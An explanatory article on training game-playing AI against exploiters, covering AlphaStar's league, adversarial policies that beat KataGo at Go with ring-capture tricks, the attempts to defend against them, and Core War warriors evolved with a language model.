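In StarCraft II, two players each gather resources, build a base and an army, and try to destroy all of the other's buildings. Each chooses one of three races with different units. A game lasts about ten minutes and involves thousands of actions, each chosen from about 10^26 possibilities. Players can see enemy units only near their own, so they often have to decide what army to build before they know what it will face.

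Many armies in StarCraft II beat one another in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors. DeepMind's blog post *AlphaStar* (2019) gives three units, Void Rays, Stalkers and Immortals, as an example. An agent trained by plain self-play can therefore cycle through armies and lose the ability to beat earlier ones.

Agents trained by self-play may also never discover some strategies. Suppose an agent fights well with ground units. When it first builds aircraft, it uses them badly and loses more often, so reinforcement learning steers it back to ground units. Winning with aircraft takes thousands of well-chosen steps, which random variation is very unlikely to produce.

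For this reason, Vinyals and colleagues first trained every agent to imitate people, using 971,000 recorded games. The imitating agent was better than 84% of ranked players. During reinforcement learning, the researchers penalised agents for acting differently from the imitating agent, and sometimes rewarded the main agents for copying the opening of a randomly chosen human game. In a smaller experiment, agents trained without human data reached an Elo rating of 149, compared with 1540 for agents trained with it.

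### The league

Each race had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. All 12 agents kept learning, and the system periodically added a frozen copy of each to the league as a permanent opponent. After 44 days the league had almost 900 players.

| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Train against | Each other and the whole league | Main agents, current and past | The whole league |
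| Add a frozen copy | Every 2 billion steps | On winning over 70% of games against all three main agents, or after 4 billion steps | On winning over 70% of games against every player in the league, or after 2 billion steps |
| Restart from the imitating agent | Never | After every frozen copy | After a frozen copy, with 25% probability |

A main exploiter has to beat only the main agents, so it can use a risky strategy that would lose to almost anyone else. Once a copy of it joins the league, the main agents keep meeting that strategy and have to learn a defence. They also have a reason to keep the defence, much as Avida's hosts could not safely return to old functions while parasites could still infect them.

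League exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can beat. Without them, the main agents and main exploiters could share a weakness that nothing in training would expose.

With the 70% threshold, an exploiter normally joins the league only once it has a reliable way to win. The time limit stops it from training forever if it can't find one. Restarting keeps the exploiters varied, because an exploiter that carried on from its last success would probably keep refining the same trick while the main agents were already learning to stop it. The main agents never restart, so they can accumulate defences.

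### Choosing opponents

An agent that samples all its past opponents equally often, as in fictitious play, wastes many games on players it nearly always beats. AlphaStar instead uses prioritised fictitious self-play. If an agent's win rate against an opponent is x, the system gives that opponent a weight f(x), and

probability of playing an opponent = f(x) / sum of f over all candidate opponents

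Vinyals and colleagues use two versions of f. The usual one, (1 − x)^p, favours the opponents that the agent finds hardest, more strongly when p is larger. The other, x(1 − x), favours opponents of about the agent's own strength. With just three opponents, the probabilities are:

| Agent's win rate x | Equal sampling | 1 − x | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33% | 7% | 1% | 21% |
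| 0.5 | 33% | 33% | 23% | 58% |
| 0.1 | 33% | 60% | 76% | 21% |

The choice of weighting matters more in a large league. Suppose a main agent wins 95% of its games against each of 899 players and 10% against one new exploiter. With equal sampling, it would meet the exploiter once in 900 games on average, and could keep losing to it with almost no effect on its average win rate. With (1 − x)² weighting, it would meet the exploiter in about a quarter of its games.

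A weak learner that always faces the hardest opponents can lose nearly every game and learn little. Struggling main agents therefore use the weighting x(1 − x), which favors opponents they beat about half the time. While a main exploiter wins less than 20% of its games against the current main agent, it plays half of its games against the main agents' earlier versions, chosen with the same weighting, and faces stronger versions as it improves. Reduced virulence addresses the same problem by changing how the opponent is rewarded, whereas this method changes how often the learner meets each opponent.

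Main agents play 35% of their games against the current main agents, which gives the fast improvement of ordinary self-play. Another 50% are prioritised games against the whole league, which protect against forgetting. The last 15% are prioritised games against past main exploiters and any old main agents that the learner can no longer beat. If there are no such opponents, those games are self-play instead.

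### How much the exploiters helped

Vinyals and colleagues tested the parts of the league in shorter runs with one race and one map:

| League | Main agents' Elo rating | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| Main agents and main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| Main agents and both kinds of exploiter | 1824 | 62% |

Relative population performance compares two whole leagues. Each side plays the equilibrium mixture of its own agents, and the score is the share of games the first league wins. A league scores badly if some mixture of agents in the other league exploits it.

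Both kinds of exploiter therefore helped, but the evidence is limited. The population score covers only exploits that these leagues found, and all the agents started by imitating the same human games. The rating test may also favour the full league slightly, because the opponents included 20 league exploiters from a full league run.

Another comparison used only main agents and varied how they chose opponents. The researchers measured forgetting by an agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training. Plain self-play reached a rating of 1519, but its lowest win rate was only 46%. Sampling past players equally gave a lowest win rate of about 70% but a rating of only 1143. Prioritised sampling raised the rating to 1273, and an even mix of prioritised games and self-play reached 1540, again with a lowest win rate of about 70%. This suggests that agents improved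 quickly by playing their latest copy, while also playing older versions reduced forgetting.

Unlike the exploiters, the main agents in the full league improved fairly steadily, with new versions consistently beating old ones. Vinyals and colleagues counted cycles of three players in which each beat the next at least 70% of the time. About 3,000,000 cycles included at least one exploiter, while only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. Exploiters outnumbered main agents, but not by nearly enough to explain the difference. The league still produced cycles, but it largely confined them to groups that included exploiters, whose general strength didn't matter.

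### What the games against people did not test

AlphaStar's final version played 30 games with each race on StarCraft's official server and ranked above 99.8% of active players. It used anonymous accounts, so opponents did not know they were playing AlphaStar and had little chance to study it. The researchers stopped an earlier round of tests when people identified the account after 50 games. They say that these games do not directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar is when the same person can play it repeatedly.

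AlphaStar still had weaknesses. Four years later, in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues pointed to published games in which Grandmaster players easily beat it with uncommon strategies. One was the Cannon Rush, in which a player attacks early by building defensive towers near the opponent's base. They blamed AlphaStar's poor scouting, which often left it unaware of what its opponent was doing.

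### Exploiters on a smaller budget

AlphaStar's league ran on 3,072 specialised processor cores. In *TStarBot-X*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) tried to reproduce it with 288 graphics processors, one race and one map. They estimate that AlphaStar's league as a whole processed training data about 50 times as fast as theirs.

Their first league had one main agent, two main exploiters and two league exploiters. The main agent improved, but after five days nearly all the agents were building the same five kinds of unit. The exploiters had too little time to find anything new. Each attempt would have taken more than ten days if they had trained for as many steps as AlphaStar's exploiters did. With fewer steps, an exploiter that restarted from the imitating agent could hardly catch up with the main agent, and the gap grew as training went on.

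Han and colleagues gave the exploiters a head start. They made six versions of the imitating agent, each specialised in a particular unit or strategy, and restarted some exploiters from those. Other exploiters continued from an earlier exploiter, chosen because it either had the best record against the main agent or won 20% to 50% of those games. They dropped league exploiters, which were too weak to be useful at this scale.

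Agents in the new league used a much wider range of units and buildings. The main agent won nine of ten games against two players from Master, the tier below Grandmaster. However, using a wide range of units doesn't prove that an agent is hard to exploit, and the six specialised starting points may account for much of the variety.

The main agent can also overfit to a strong exploiter. In Han and colleagues' league, a successful exploiter walled off its base and then attacked by air. For a while, the main agent built anti-aircraft defences whenever any opponent walled off its base, even if it had seen no aircraft. Adding several strong exploiters with similar strategies in quick succession also disrupted the main agent's training.

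### Giving exploiters a goal

When Huang and colleagues reimplemented AlphaStar, their exploiters became less able to beat the main agent as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues had also seen their main exploiters get weaker, and took this as a sign that the main agents were becoming robust. Huang and colleagues suspected that weaknesses remained but had become too hard to find by undirected search.

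Their system, ROA-Star, therefore assigns many exploiters a strategy taken from a human game and rewards them for following it until their next restart. Some exploiters get strategies that already work well for the main agent, so they start from its latest policy and look for better ways to carry them out. Others get strategies that the main agent carries out poorly, and start from the imitating agent. ROA-Star also trains its agents to predict what the opponent has built out of sight, and rewards them for scouting that improves the prediction.

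After five days of training, the researchers played the main agents from five versions of the system against one another:

| Version | Lowest win rate against any other main agent |
|---|---|
| Reimplemented AlphaStar | 6% |
| With randomly chosen strategies for exploiters | 12% |
| With opponent prediction and scouting | 19% |
| With deliberately chosen strategies for exploiters | 21% |
| ROA-Star, with chosen strategies, prediction and scouting | 50% |

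Better exploiters therefore explain only part of the improvement. An agent also has to notice which strategy it is facing before it can use the defence it has learned.

After ten days, Huang and colleagues tested the two main agents against every player in both leagues. The reimplemented AlphaStar won 70.2% of its games on average, but only 1% against its worst opponent. ROA-Star averaged 84.1% and won 44% against its worst opponent. This supports their suspicion that weaker exploiters do not mean a stronger main agent. The 1% figure does not describe the original AlphaStar, which trained for longer and with far more computing power.

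Huang and colleagues also tested whether professional players could learn to exploit ROA-Star, which AlphaStar's anonymous games did not test. After ROA-Star had trained for 50 days, three professionals each played 20 games against it, and the researchers encouraged them to look for weaknesses. ROA-Star did well at first, but its win rate fell as the professionals learned its habits. It won 10, 12 and 10 games against the three players, so none of them found a strategy that beat it consistently within 20 games.

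### Faster exploiters

An exploiter usually finds out whether its strategy works only when the game ends. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, give it feedback after every action by using the victim's own judgement. Many game-playing agents estimate how well they will do after each action open to them. Leaving out a discount factor close to 1, the exploiter's reward is

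ordinary reward − α × victim's estimate for its best next action

The exploiter therefore gets more reward for actions that lower the victim's estimate of its own prospects. The researchers keep α small because that estimate can be wrong. They also subtract a constant so that the extra term is never positive, because otherwise the exploiter could collect reward by prolonging the game.

They tested the method in duels from the sword-fighting game *For Honor*. In 100 hours, it produced 16 exploiters that each won 85% of their games against the current main agent, while ordinary exploiter training produced 13. They then compared the main agents from each method's best run. The one trained with the new exploiters won 80% of its duels against the one trained with ordinary exploiters. It also won 66% against a main agent whose exploiters had earned extra reward for landing hits, and 70% against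 one whose exploiters had been penalised for taking hits.

The method needs access to the victim's internal estimates, which is easy when one team trains both agents but often impossible otherwise. It may also help least with the most surprising weaknesses. If the victim's estimate stays high while it is losing, the exploiter gets no early sign that its strategy is working.

### Later leagues, and a poker player that exploits others

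Some recent systems keep a pool of past opponents, as AlphaStar did, but leave out the exploiters. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws 75% of a racing agent's opponents from its own past copies and the rest from a fixed pool of 20 varied racers. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) uses prioritised sampling from a pool of one strong existing agent and the learner's own past copies.

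*Learning to Contest* (2026) trains groups of cooperative agents against exploiters to protect them from a selfish member. On its scale, 1 is a fair outcome and 6 is the result for an unprotected group. Groups trained against a growing pool of exploiters scored between 1.20 and 1.51 when they met a newly trained exploiter. Groups trained against a single fixed opponent that always claimed the resource scored between 1.90 and 2.24. However, when competition for the resource was strong, the simple strategy of always claiming it did better against the protected groups than the trained exploiter had. A trained exploiter's result is therefore only a lower bound on how exploitable a group is.

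In poker, a league can train an agent to exploit others as well as to resist exploitation. Most strong poker programs aim for a Nash equilibrium, which is safe but doesn't take full advantage of weak players. In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) trained an agent against a league of its best past versions, a pool of other past versions, and a set of deliberately flawed players, such as one that nearly always raises and one that nearly always folds. The agent also sees a record of earlier hands against the same opponent, so it can infer what kind of player it is facing.

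They tested it in Leduc Hold'em, a simplified poker game with six cards. The results below are average winnings per hand, in units of the standard bet:

| | Flawed players from training | New flawed players |
|---|---|---|
| With the record of earlier hands | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| Same agent without the record | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Nash equilibrium strategy | 0.41 | 0.53 |

A perfect best response to each player would win about 1.53 per hand on average against the first group and 1.92 against the second, so the agent won about 72% and 60% of the maximum, respectively. It won slightly more per hand from new opponents than from familiar ones, so it had learned more than a separate trick for each training partner.

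Murgoci and colleagues also report that the agent nearly breaks even against an equilibrium player. This is only weak evidence that it is safe, because a very exploitable strategy can break even too. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing paper breaks even against a player who chooses each move with equal probability. The flawed players in the Leduc tests all followed fixed rules, whereas a cleverer opponent might pretend to be weak, wait for the agent to adjust, and then exploit the adjustment.

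### Whether a population is necessary

The strongest evidence against elaborate populations comes from the games in which Rudolph and colleagues measured exploitability exactly. These were Liar's Dice and four versions of tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. Each game has about 6 million to 27 million situations that a player can tell apart. They tried 50 settings for each of seven algorithms, then reran the best five from new random starts. The three ordinary reinforcement-learning methods, all trained by self-play, performed about equally well. Policy-space response oracles mostly did much worse, though they sometimes found an equilibrium in one of the Hex games.

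Rudolph and colleagues suggest that ordinary methods had looked bad partly because researchers tuned them poorly. The methods needed a stronger penalty on extreme policies than is usual in single-player problems. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a newer method of the same general type with exploitability more than 15% lower than its competitors'.

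These results don't show that AlphaStar's exploiters were unnecessary. Rudolph and colleagues tested only the original version of each population method and did not test a league with exploiters. They stopped every run after 10 million steps, although preliminary tests suggested that all the algorithms would have kept improving. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) adds that such games require little or no difficult exploration. In StarCraft, finding strategies is a large part of the problem, and exploiters help with that as well as with cycles.

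Plain self-play has since succeeded in a larger game. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained an agent for a strategy game in which two players spread armies across a partly hidden map and try to capture each other's base. The agent trained only against its current self, without human data. Random play almost never captures a distant base, so they started with the bases a few steps apart and gradually separated them. For the final policy, they used a running average of the agent's parameters, which played better than the latest parameters.

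After seven days of training on four GPUs, the agent was superhuman. It came first in all ten weekly rankings over two months, and beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. Straka and colleagues note that a similar single learner has also become superhuman at Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces.

Generals.io is much simpler than StarCraft, with only one kind of army, so it offers fewer strategies to overlook. The 256-game match is still better evidence of robustness than AlphaStar's anonymous games, because it gave the human player time to look for a weakness. But even an expert can try far fewer strategies than an exploiter trained to beat the agent.

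## KataGo: weak players that beat a superhuman one

Researchers have also trained exploiters against agents that had already finished training, to find weaknesses that self-play did not fix. The best-known example is KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. It plays far better than people do, but in 2022 it lost almost every game to an opponent that human amateurs could beat. That opponent's training method came from an earlier experiment with simulated robots.

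### Robots that win by falling over

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, attacked agents that another group had trained by self-play to control humanoid robots in a physics simulator. In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. In another, a kicker takes a penalty against a goalkeeper. In a third, two sumo wrestlers each try to stay standing longer than the other. Each agent receives the positions of its own joints and its opponent's.

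The researchers froze each victim and used ordinary reinforcement learning to train an adversary against it, rewarded only for winning. The adversaries trained for 20 million time steps, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. That was less than 3% of the victims' training, which lasted at least 680 million time steps.

The adversarial blocker never stands up. It lies contorted on the ground, and the runner falls over without touching it. This blocker won 86% of its games, compared with 47% for a normal one. The adversarial goalkeeper doesn't stand up either. A wrestler loses as soon as it falls, so the adversarial wrestler learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. Against two other victims, the kneeling wrestler won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than normal opponents did.

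To find out why the runner fell, Gleave and colleagues blinded it to the blocker by replacing the blocker's position in its input with a fixed, typical starting position. The blinded runner did worse against a normal blocker, which won 78% of games instead of 47%, but it won 99% of its games against the adversary. The adversary had therefore been winning because of how its posture affected the runner's network, not by physically getting in the way.

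An unfamiliar opponent is not enough to produce this effect. Blockers and wrestlers that moved at random, or didn't move at all, won less than 1% of their games. The postures that work are rare, and training has to find them.

Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate to about 10%. A runner retrained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against a normal blocker, while one retrained against both became somewhat worse against the normal blocker. Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the retrained runners. These won at least as often as the original had, but they did it by tripping the runner, which is closer to real blocking. The researchers took this as a sign that many rounds of retraining might eventually leave only legitimate ways to win.

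These robots were clumsier than people, so the weakness might have come from generally poor play. Go was a better test because Go programs were already superhuman.

### Training an adversary for KataGo

KataGo chooses its moves with a neural network and a search. For a given position, the network suggests promising moves and estimates each player's chance of winning. The search plays out possible continuations and uses the network to evaluate them, one position per step. More steps make the program stronger. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) put the superhuman threshold at 64 steps per move.

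Wang and colleagues trained an adversary, starting from a random network, against a frozen copy of KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position, but could not look inside it or change it. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because copying KataGo's would have made it a normal Go player. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. A program in self-play can use its own network for this because its opponent is a copy of itself.

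A random player would lose every game to the finished KataGo and learn very little, a problem called disengagement that Cartlidge and Bullock studied. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained their adversary against an early version of KataGo that used no search. Whenever the adversary won often enough, they moved it on to a later version. Once it reached the latest version, they gradually increased the amount of search KataGo used.

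### The passing trick and the ring trick

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and each tries to control more of the board. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A player may also pass, and the game ends when both pass in a row.

The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too soon. It secured one corner of the board and left a few stray stones in the much larger area that KataGo controlled. Human players would agree that the stray stones were lost and count the area for KataGo. But KataGo's developers had trained it with a scoring rule for computers, under which an empty area counts for a player only if it contains no enemy stones. KataGo had time to capture the stray stones but passed instead. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and won with its corner.

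When KataGo played without search, this adversary beat it in 99.9% of games, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues easily fixed the weakness by adding a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it still had moves to make outside its own secure territory. The adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games.

Repeating the attack on the patched program produced an adversary with a much more serious trick. It places a group of stones and gets KataGo to surround them, so that KataGo's stones join up in a large ring. The adversary then closes in from outside, leaving the ring between enemy stones on both sides with fewer and fewer empty points next to it. A person would notice the danger and could easily save the ring, but KataGo plays elsewhere until it is too late, and the adversary captures the whole ring at once. For most of the game, often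 until one move before the capture, KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at over 99%.

The ring trick also worked on KataGo without the patch, and search did not prevent it:

| KataGo's search steps per move | Games | Adversary's win rate | Lower bound on KataGo's exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% | 0.95 |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% | 0.64 |
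| 10 million | 50 | 72% | 0.44 |

The last column counts a win as 1 and a loss as −1, and assumes that the players take each colour equally often, which makes the value of the game 0. The bottom two rows are based on few games, but even a true win rate of 60% at 10 million steps would be remarkable. KataGo takes over an hour per move to search that much on a high-end home computer.

Training this adversary took about 2,200 days on one graphics processor, or about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Even after this much training, the adversary loses to human amateurs, so it is not a better Go player than KataGo. Giving it more than 600 search steps per move didn't help it, so it wasn't winning by looking further ahead.

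Timbers and colleagues found something similar at about the same time in a copy of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program whose design KataGo follows. The opponent they trained won 90% of its games against the copy when the copy played without search, and 65% when the copy searched 800 steps per move.

### People and other programs

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned the ring trick by studying the adversary's games. Pelrine then played on a public Go server without a computer's help and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that had no connection with the researchers. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would expect to beat any human or machine.

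Ordinary good play achieves much less. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026. Shin received two free stones and had five hours to think, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. In the deciding game, Shin avoided fights and built secure territory. The two sets of games took place under different conditions, but the gap between receiving two stones and giving nine is very large.

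The ring trick also works on other Go programs. Without retraining, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both of which are superhuman. These rates are low, partly because the adversary was using KataGo's network to predict the moves of programs that play differently, but a player that loses to amateurs should win almost none of these games. People adapt better than the adversary did, and have used the trick to beat Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and several other leading programs.

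Go players had used KataGo as a practice partner and analysis tool since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before they trained an opponent to look for one.

### What this does to the claim about strong players

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. This cycle spans nearly the full range of skill in Go. Czarnecki and colleagues had claimed that cycles become rarer as players get stronger. If KataGo were strong enough for this to apply, weak opponents should not have been able to beat it.

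The cycle is consistent with the claim for perfect play, because a perfect player would never lose a ring that it could save and so couldn't be exploited this way. But the claim is reassuring only if people can tell when a program has reached the narrow part of the spinning top, and KataGo shows that results against ordinary opponents aren't enough to tell. Either KataGo is further from perfect play than those results suggest, or the top is still wide at KataGo's level.

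The experiments behind the claim could easily have missed such a cycle, because they did not train exploiters against their best agents.

### Teaching KataGo about rings

KataGo's creator, David Wu, began training it against the ring trick in December 2022. At first, 0.08% of its practice games started from hand-made positions with a ring attack in progress. Wu added more positions as players found new versions of the trick, and the share rose to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo searching only 32 steps per move. Wang and colleagues then retrained the adversary for about 1,150 more processor-days, and it won 47% of its games against KataGo searching 4,096 steps per move.

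Tseng and colleagues, a team that included several of the same people, tested later versions of this defence and tried two others. One defence put a victim through nine rounds of attack and retraining. The other replaced KataGo's type of network with a transformer. Every defended program lost to a newly trained adversary, although the results depended heavily on how much the victim searched:

| Defence | Adversary | Victim's search steps per move | Adversary's win rate |
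|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | New "gift" trick | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Retrained ring trick | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Retrained ring trick | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Adversary from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Newly trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Newly trained adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
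| Transformer | Retrained ring trick | 65,536 | 78% |

These adversaries play badly, so they should almost never beat a robust program. Even a win rate below 50% is therefore evidence that KataGo is exploitable. Normally it would not be, since a slightly weaker opponent could win that often by good play.

Tseng and colleagues report that, against the defence based on hand-made positions, retraining restored the ring trick from no wins to a 92% win rate, using 8% of the computation that went into the defence. Deeper search by the victim lowers that figure, as the table shows. According to the researchers' companion website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the adversary with a 65% win rate against the December 2023 version won only 27% of its games when KataGo searched 65,536 steps. Wu then added positions from the new attacks to the training data. A further adversary, which induced larger and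 more elongated rings, still won more than half of its games against the May 2024 version at the same search depth.

In the gift trick, KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones for no good reason. KataGo would normally capture one stone back, but the adversary has arranged the stones so that the recapture would recreate an earlier position of the whole board, which the rules forbid. One of the adversary's groups, which had looked lost, then survives. This adversary needed only 6% as much computing power as the victim. The trick works less well than the ring trick when KataGo searches deeply.

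### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The hand-made positions covered only attacks that somebody had already found. Tseng and colleagues therefore set up an arms race between one victim and one adversary, starting with KataGo and the original ring adversary:

1. Retrain the victim until its win rate against a frozen copy of the adversary stops improving. These games make up 18% of its practice, and the rest is self-play, so that it does not forget normal Go.
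2. Retrain the adversary against a frozen copy of the new victim, until it wins most games or reaches a limit on computing power.
3. Repeat with the new pair.

Within each round, new victims using at least 16 search steps per move usually beat the adversary they had trained against and all earlier adversaries. But they rarely won every game, even though their opponents followed weak strategies that people could beat.

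The ninth and last adversary still won 42% of its games against the ninth victim at 65,536 steps, after using 26% as much computing power as that victim. Like all the others, it won by capturing rings, though the rings and the stones inside them changed slightly from round to round. People find these versions about equally easy to handle, but a victim that had learned to stop some of them could still lose to the next.

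Tseng and colleagues also trained an adversary that had taken no part in the nine rounds, starting from an early adversary that did not yet use rings. It found its own version of the trick. *Iterated adversarial training*, a page of annotated games from the project, describes how the adversary first gets the victim to form "bamboo joints", a normally efficient arrangement of two pairs of stones with a gap between them. In one game, the first joint appears at move 24, and by move 102 the joints are part of a large ring.

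Training this adversary took less than 5% of the compute used to train the victim, and it won 81% of its games at 512 search steps. At 256 steps, its win rate passed 60% earlier in training than the original adversary's had against the undefended KataGo. So nine rounds of training had not made the victim noticeably harder to attack at these levels of search, which are already superhuman. The training did help at 4,096 steps, where the adversary won only 4% of its games and had stopped improving. By contrast, the original adversary had quickly learned to beat the undefended KataGo with that much search.

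Each new adversary in this arms race started from the previous one, which probably limited how much the victim could learn. As long as some version of a ring still worked, training put little pressure on the adversaries to find other attacks. AlphaStar's developers avoided this problem by restarting their exploiters.

Computing power was the other limit. Training the adversary to find attacks took 18 times as much of it as retraining the victim. Tseng and colleagues suggest looking for less compute-intensive ways to find attacks. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that needs no trained adversary and searches for situations that an agent handles badly. An adversary must not only find such a situation but also steer the victim into it with legal moves.

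### Why the ring trick works

One explanation is the network's design. KataGo and the other affected programs use convolutional networks, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points. Wu suggested that such a network might learn a local method of judging whether a group will survive, and that this method works for ordinary groups but fails for large rings.

In *Go has been un-solved*, an online discussion of the attack, Wu theorized that KataGo learned to count the empty points next to a group in a way that works when the stones branch like a tree but fails when they form a loop. For example, a method that passes a running total from stone to stone could go round a loop and count the same points again. Another participant objected that KataGo can solve simpler problems about groups with empty points inside them. Wu replied that this supports the theory, because KataGo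 fails consistently only when there is a large loop.

Tseng and colleagues tested whether convolution causes the weakness by training a transformer, in which every point can exchange information with every other point in a single layer. Their program reached about the level of the best human players when it searched 32,768 steps per move, and it won two of three games against professionals. Its training data included no games played by a convolutional program. Without retraining, the original ring adversary still won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 steps per move, and a retrained version won 78% at 65,536 steps. The transformer misjudged rings even on an 11-by-11 board.

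This is good evidence that convolution isn't the cause, though Tseng and colleagues note that a much deeper transformer might behave differently. KataGo's network was also never purely local, because one of Wu's first improvements on AlphaZero's design let it gather information from the whole board within a layer.

Self-play is a better candidate, since all the affected programs, including the transformer, learned from it. A program that plays only against itself always meets an opponent that makes the same mistakes. If it evaluates an endangered ring as safe, neither side will try to capture the ring, and the mistake won't lose the game. Rings therefore stay rare in the training games, and the network evaluates them using patterns it learned from ordinary groups.

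The Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* gives an example of such a habit. An eye is an empty point enclosed by a group, and a group with two real eyes is safe because the opponent cannot fill both. Players have a rule of thumb that an eye is false, and gives no protection, if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. The rule can fail when the group forms a ring, because its stones are also connected the long way round. A group in a shape called the two-headed dragon survives with two eyes that would count as false under the rule. People make this mistake too, but they usually stop after somebody explains it.

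Narrow experience from self-play explains why the programs had learned so little about rings to begin with, but not why they learn so much less than a person would from the examples that researchers add. KataGo and the nine-round victim trained on many examples of rings and still lost to new versions. Wu says that KataGo now judges the vast majority of the old problem positions correctly, but he considers the underlying problem unsolved. Rings differ in size, in the number of empty points around them, in the eyes they contain and in the fights nearby, and there are far too many combinations to cover by hand.

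Wang and colleagues looked for the problem inside the network by comparing its activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, so that the ring was complete in one and broken in the other. The activity was similar up to the 25th layer, then differed strongly in a few parts of the 26th. Training the network against the ring trick changed those same parts. This shows roughly where the network distinguishes rings from other groups, but not what calculation it gets wrong.

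KataGo has since moved to transformers. According to *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, the new networks misread complicated fights less often than the old ones with the same amount of search. They are also much stronger than the transformer that Tseng and colleagues built. But greater strength did not protect KataGo before, and if self-play is the main cause of its vulnerability, a new type of network would not remove that cause.

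Training against a more varied population might help more. Tseng and colleagues suggest policy-space response oracles, or the method behind DeepNash, a program that plays Stratego, because with either method a Go program might discover the ring trick during training and learn to stop it. They did not test either method on Go.

### Is a frozen victim a special case?

All these adversaries trained for a very large number of games against a victim that never changed, and they could query its network freely. Few opponents in practice have these advantages. A program that kept learning might adapt before an adversary found a reliable trick, and a company could limit how many games each customer plays.

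Gleave and colleagues answer that frozen agents are normal where safety matters most. Developers of a self-driving car, for instance, would test it and then stop changing it, because further learning could introduce new faults. Anyone can also download KataGo and run it privately, so its owners cannot limit or observe an attacker's practice.

The attacker needs this access to discover a trick, but not necessarily to use it. Pelrine learned the ring trick from game records and used it against a stranger's bot. Players have also beaten FineArt and Golaxy, whose code is not public. An attacker could therefore practise on an open program and then attack a closed one with similar weaknesses.

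An automated adversary still depends heavily on access to the current version of its victim. Each time the researchers or Wu retrained a victim against a known adversary, that adversary soon stopped winning, and the retraining took much less compute than a new attack. A developer who updates a program often and keeps the latest version private would make attackers rely on exploits found against older versions. Tseng and colleagues also propose defences that update the victim while an attacker is trying to learn an exploit, but all the victims in their experiments stayed frozen during the attack.

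## Language models in arms races: Core War programs and safety training

In the Go arms race, most of the computing power went into finding new attacks. Language models can reduce the computing power needed for this search, because they have learned a lot about code and conversation and can generate a new strategy in one step. Researchers have used them to evolve programs that fight each other and to train chatbots that resist misuse.

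### Core War

Core War is a 1984 programming game in which each player writes a short program, called a warrior, that tries to crash the others. The warriors share a simulated memory, usually a loop of 8,000 cells that each hold one instruction. Unlike programs in Tierra, warriors can overwrite one another.

The simulator places the warriors at random positions and runs one instruction from each in turn. An instruction called DAT stops any process that executes it, so a warrior can attack by writing DATs where an opponent is about to run. A warrior can also start extra processes, and it loses only when all its processes have stopped. Some warriors scatter DATs throughout memory, some keep copying themselves, and some search for an opponent before attacking.

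Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, used a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, to evolve warriors. Their method starts with one warrior and repeats three steps:

1. The model writes new warriors and modifies existing ones.
2. Each candidate fights all the earlier winners at once.
3. The best candidate becomes the winner of the round and never changes again.

The model receives the rules and the code it has to modify, but not the battle results, so improvement comes from selection, as in ordinary evolution.

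In a battle between N warriors that lasts T time steps, the surviving warriors split N/T points equally at each step. In a two-warrior battle, each scores 1 if both survive to the end. If one dies halfway through, it scores 0.5 and the survivor scores 1.5, so a warrior gains by surviving and by killing its opponents early.

Within each round, the search groups warriors by how many processes they start and how much memory they use, and keeps the best one in each group. This protects unusual warriors that are weak at first but may lead to something better. The search did worse when all the candidates competed for a single place, especially in later rounds.

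### Specialists and generalists

Kumar and colleagues first ran a single round of evolution against each of 294 human-written warriors. At least one evolved warrior beat or tied with 283 of them (96%), but a single evolved warrior beat or tied with only 28% on average. The evolved warriors are exploiters, each trained on one victim. The search found a weakness in nearly every human-written program but did not produce strong all-round players.

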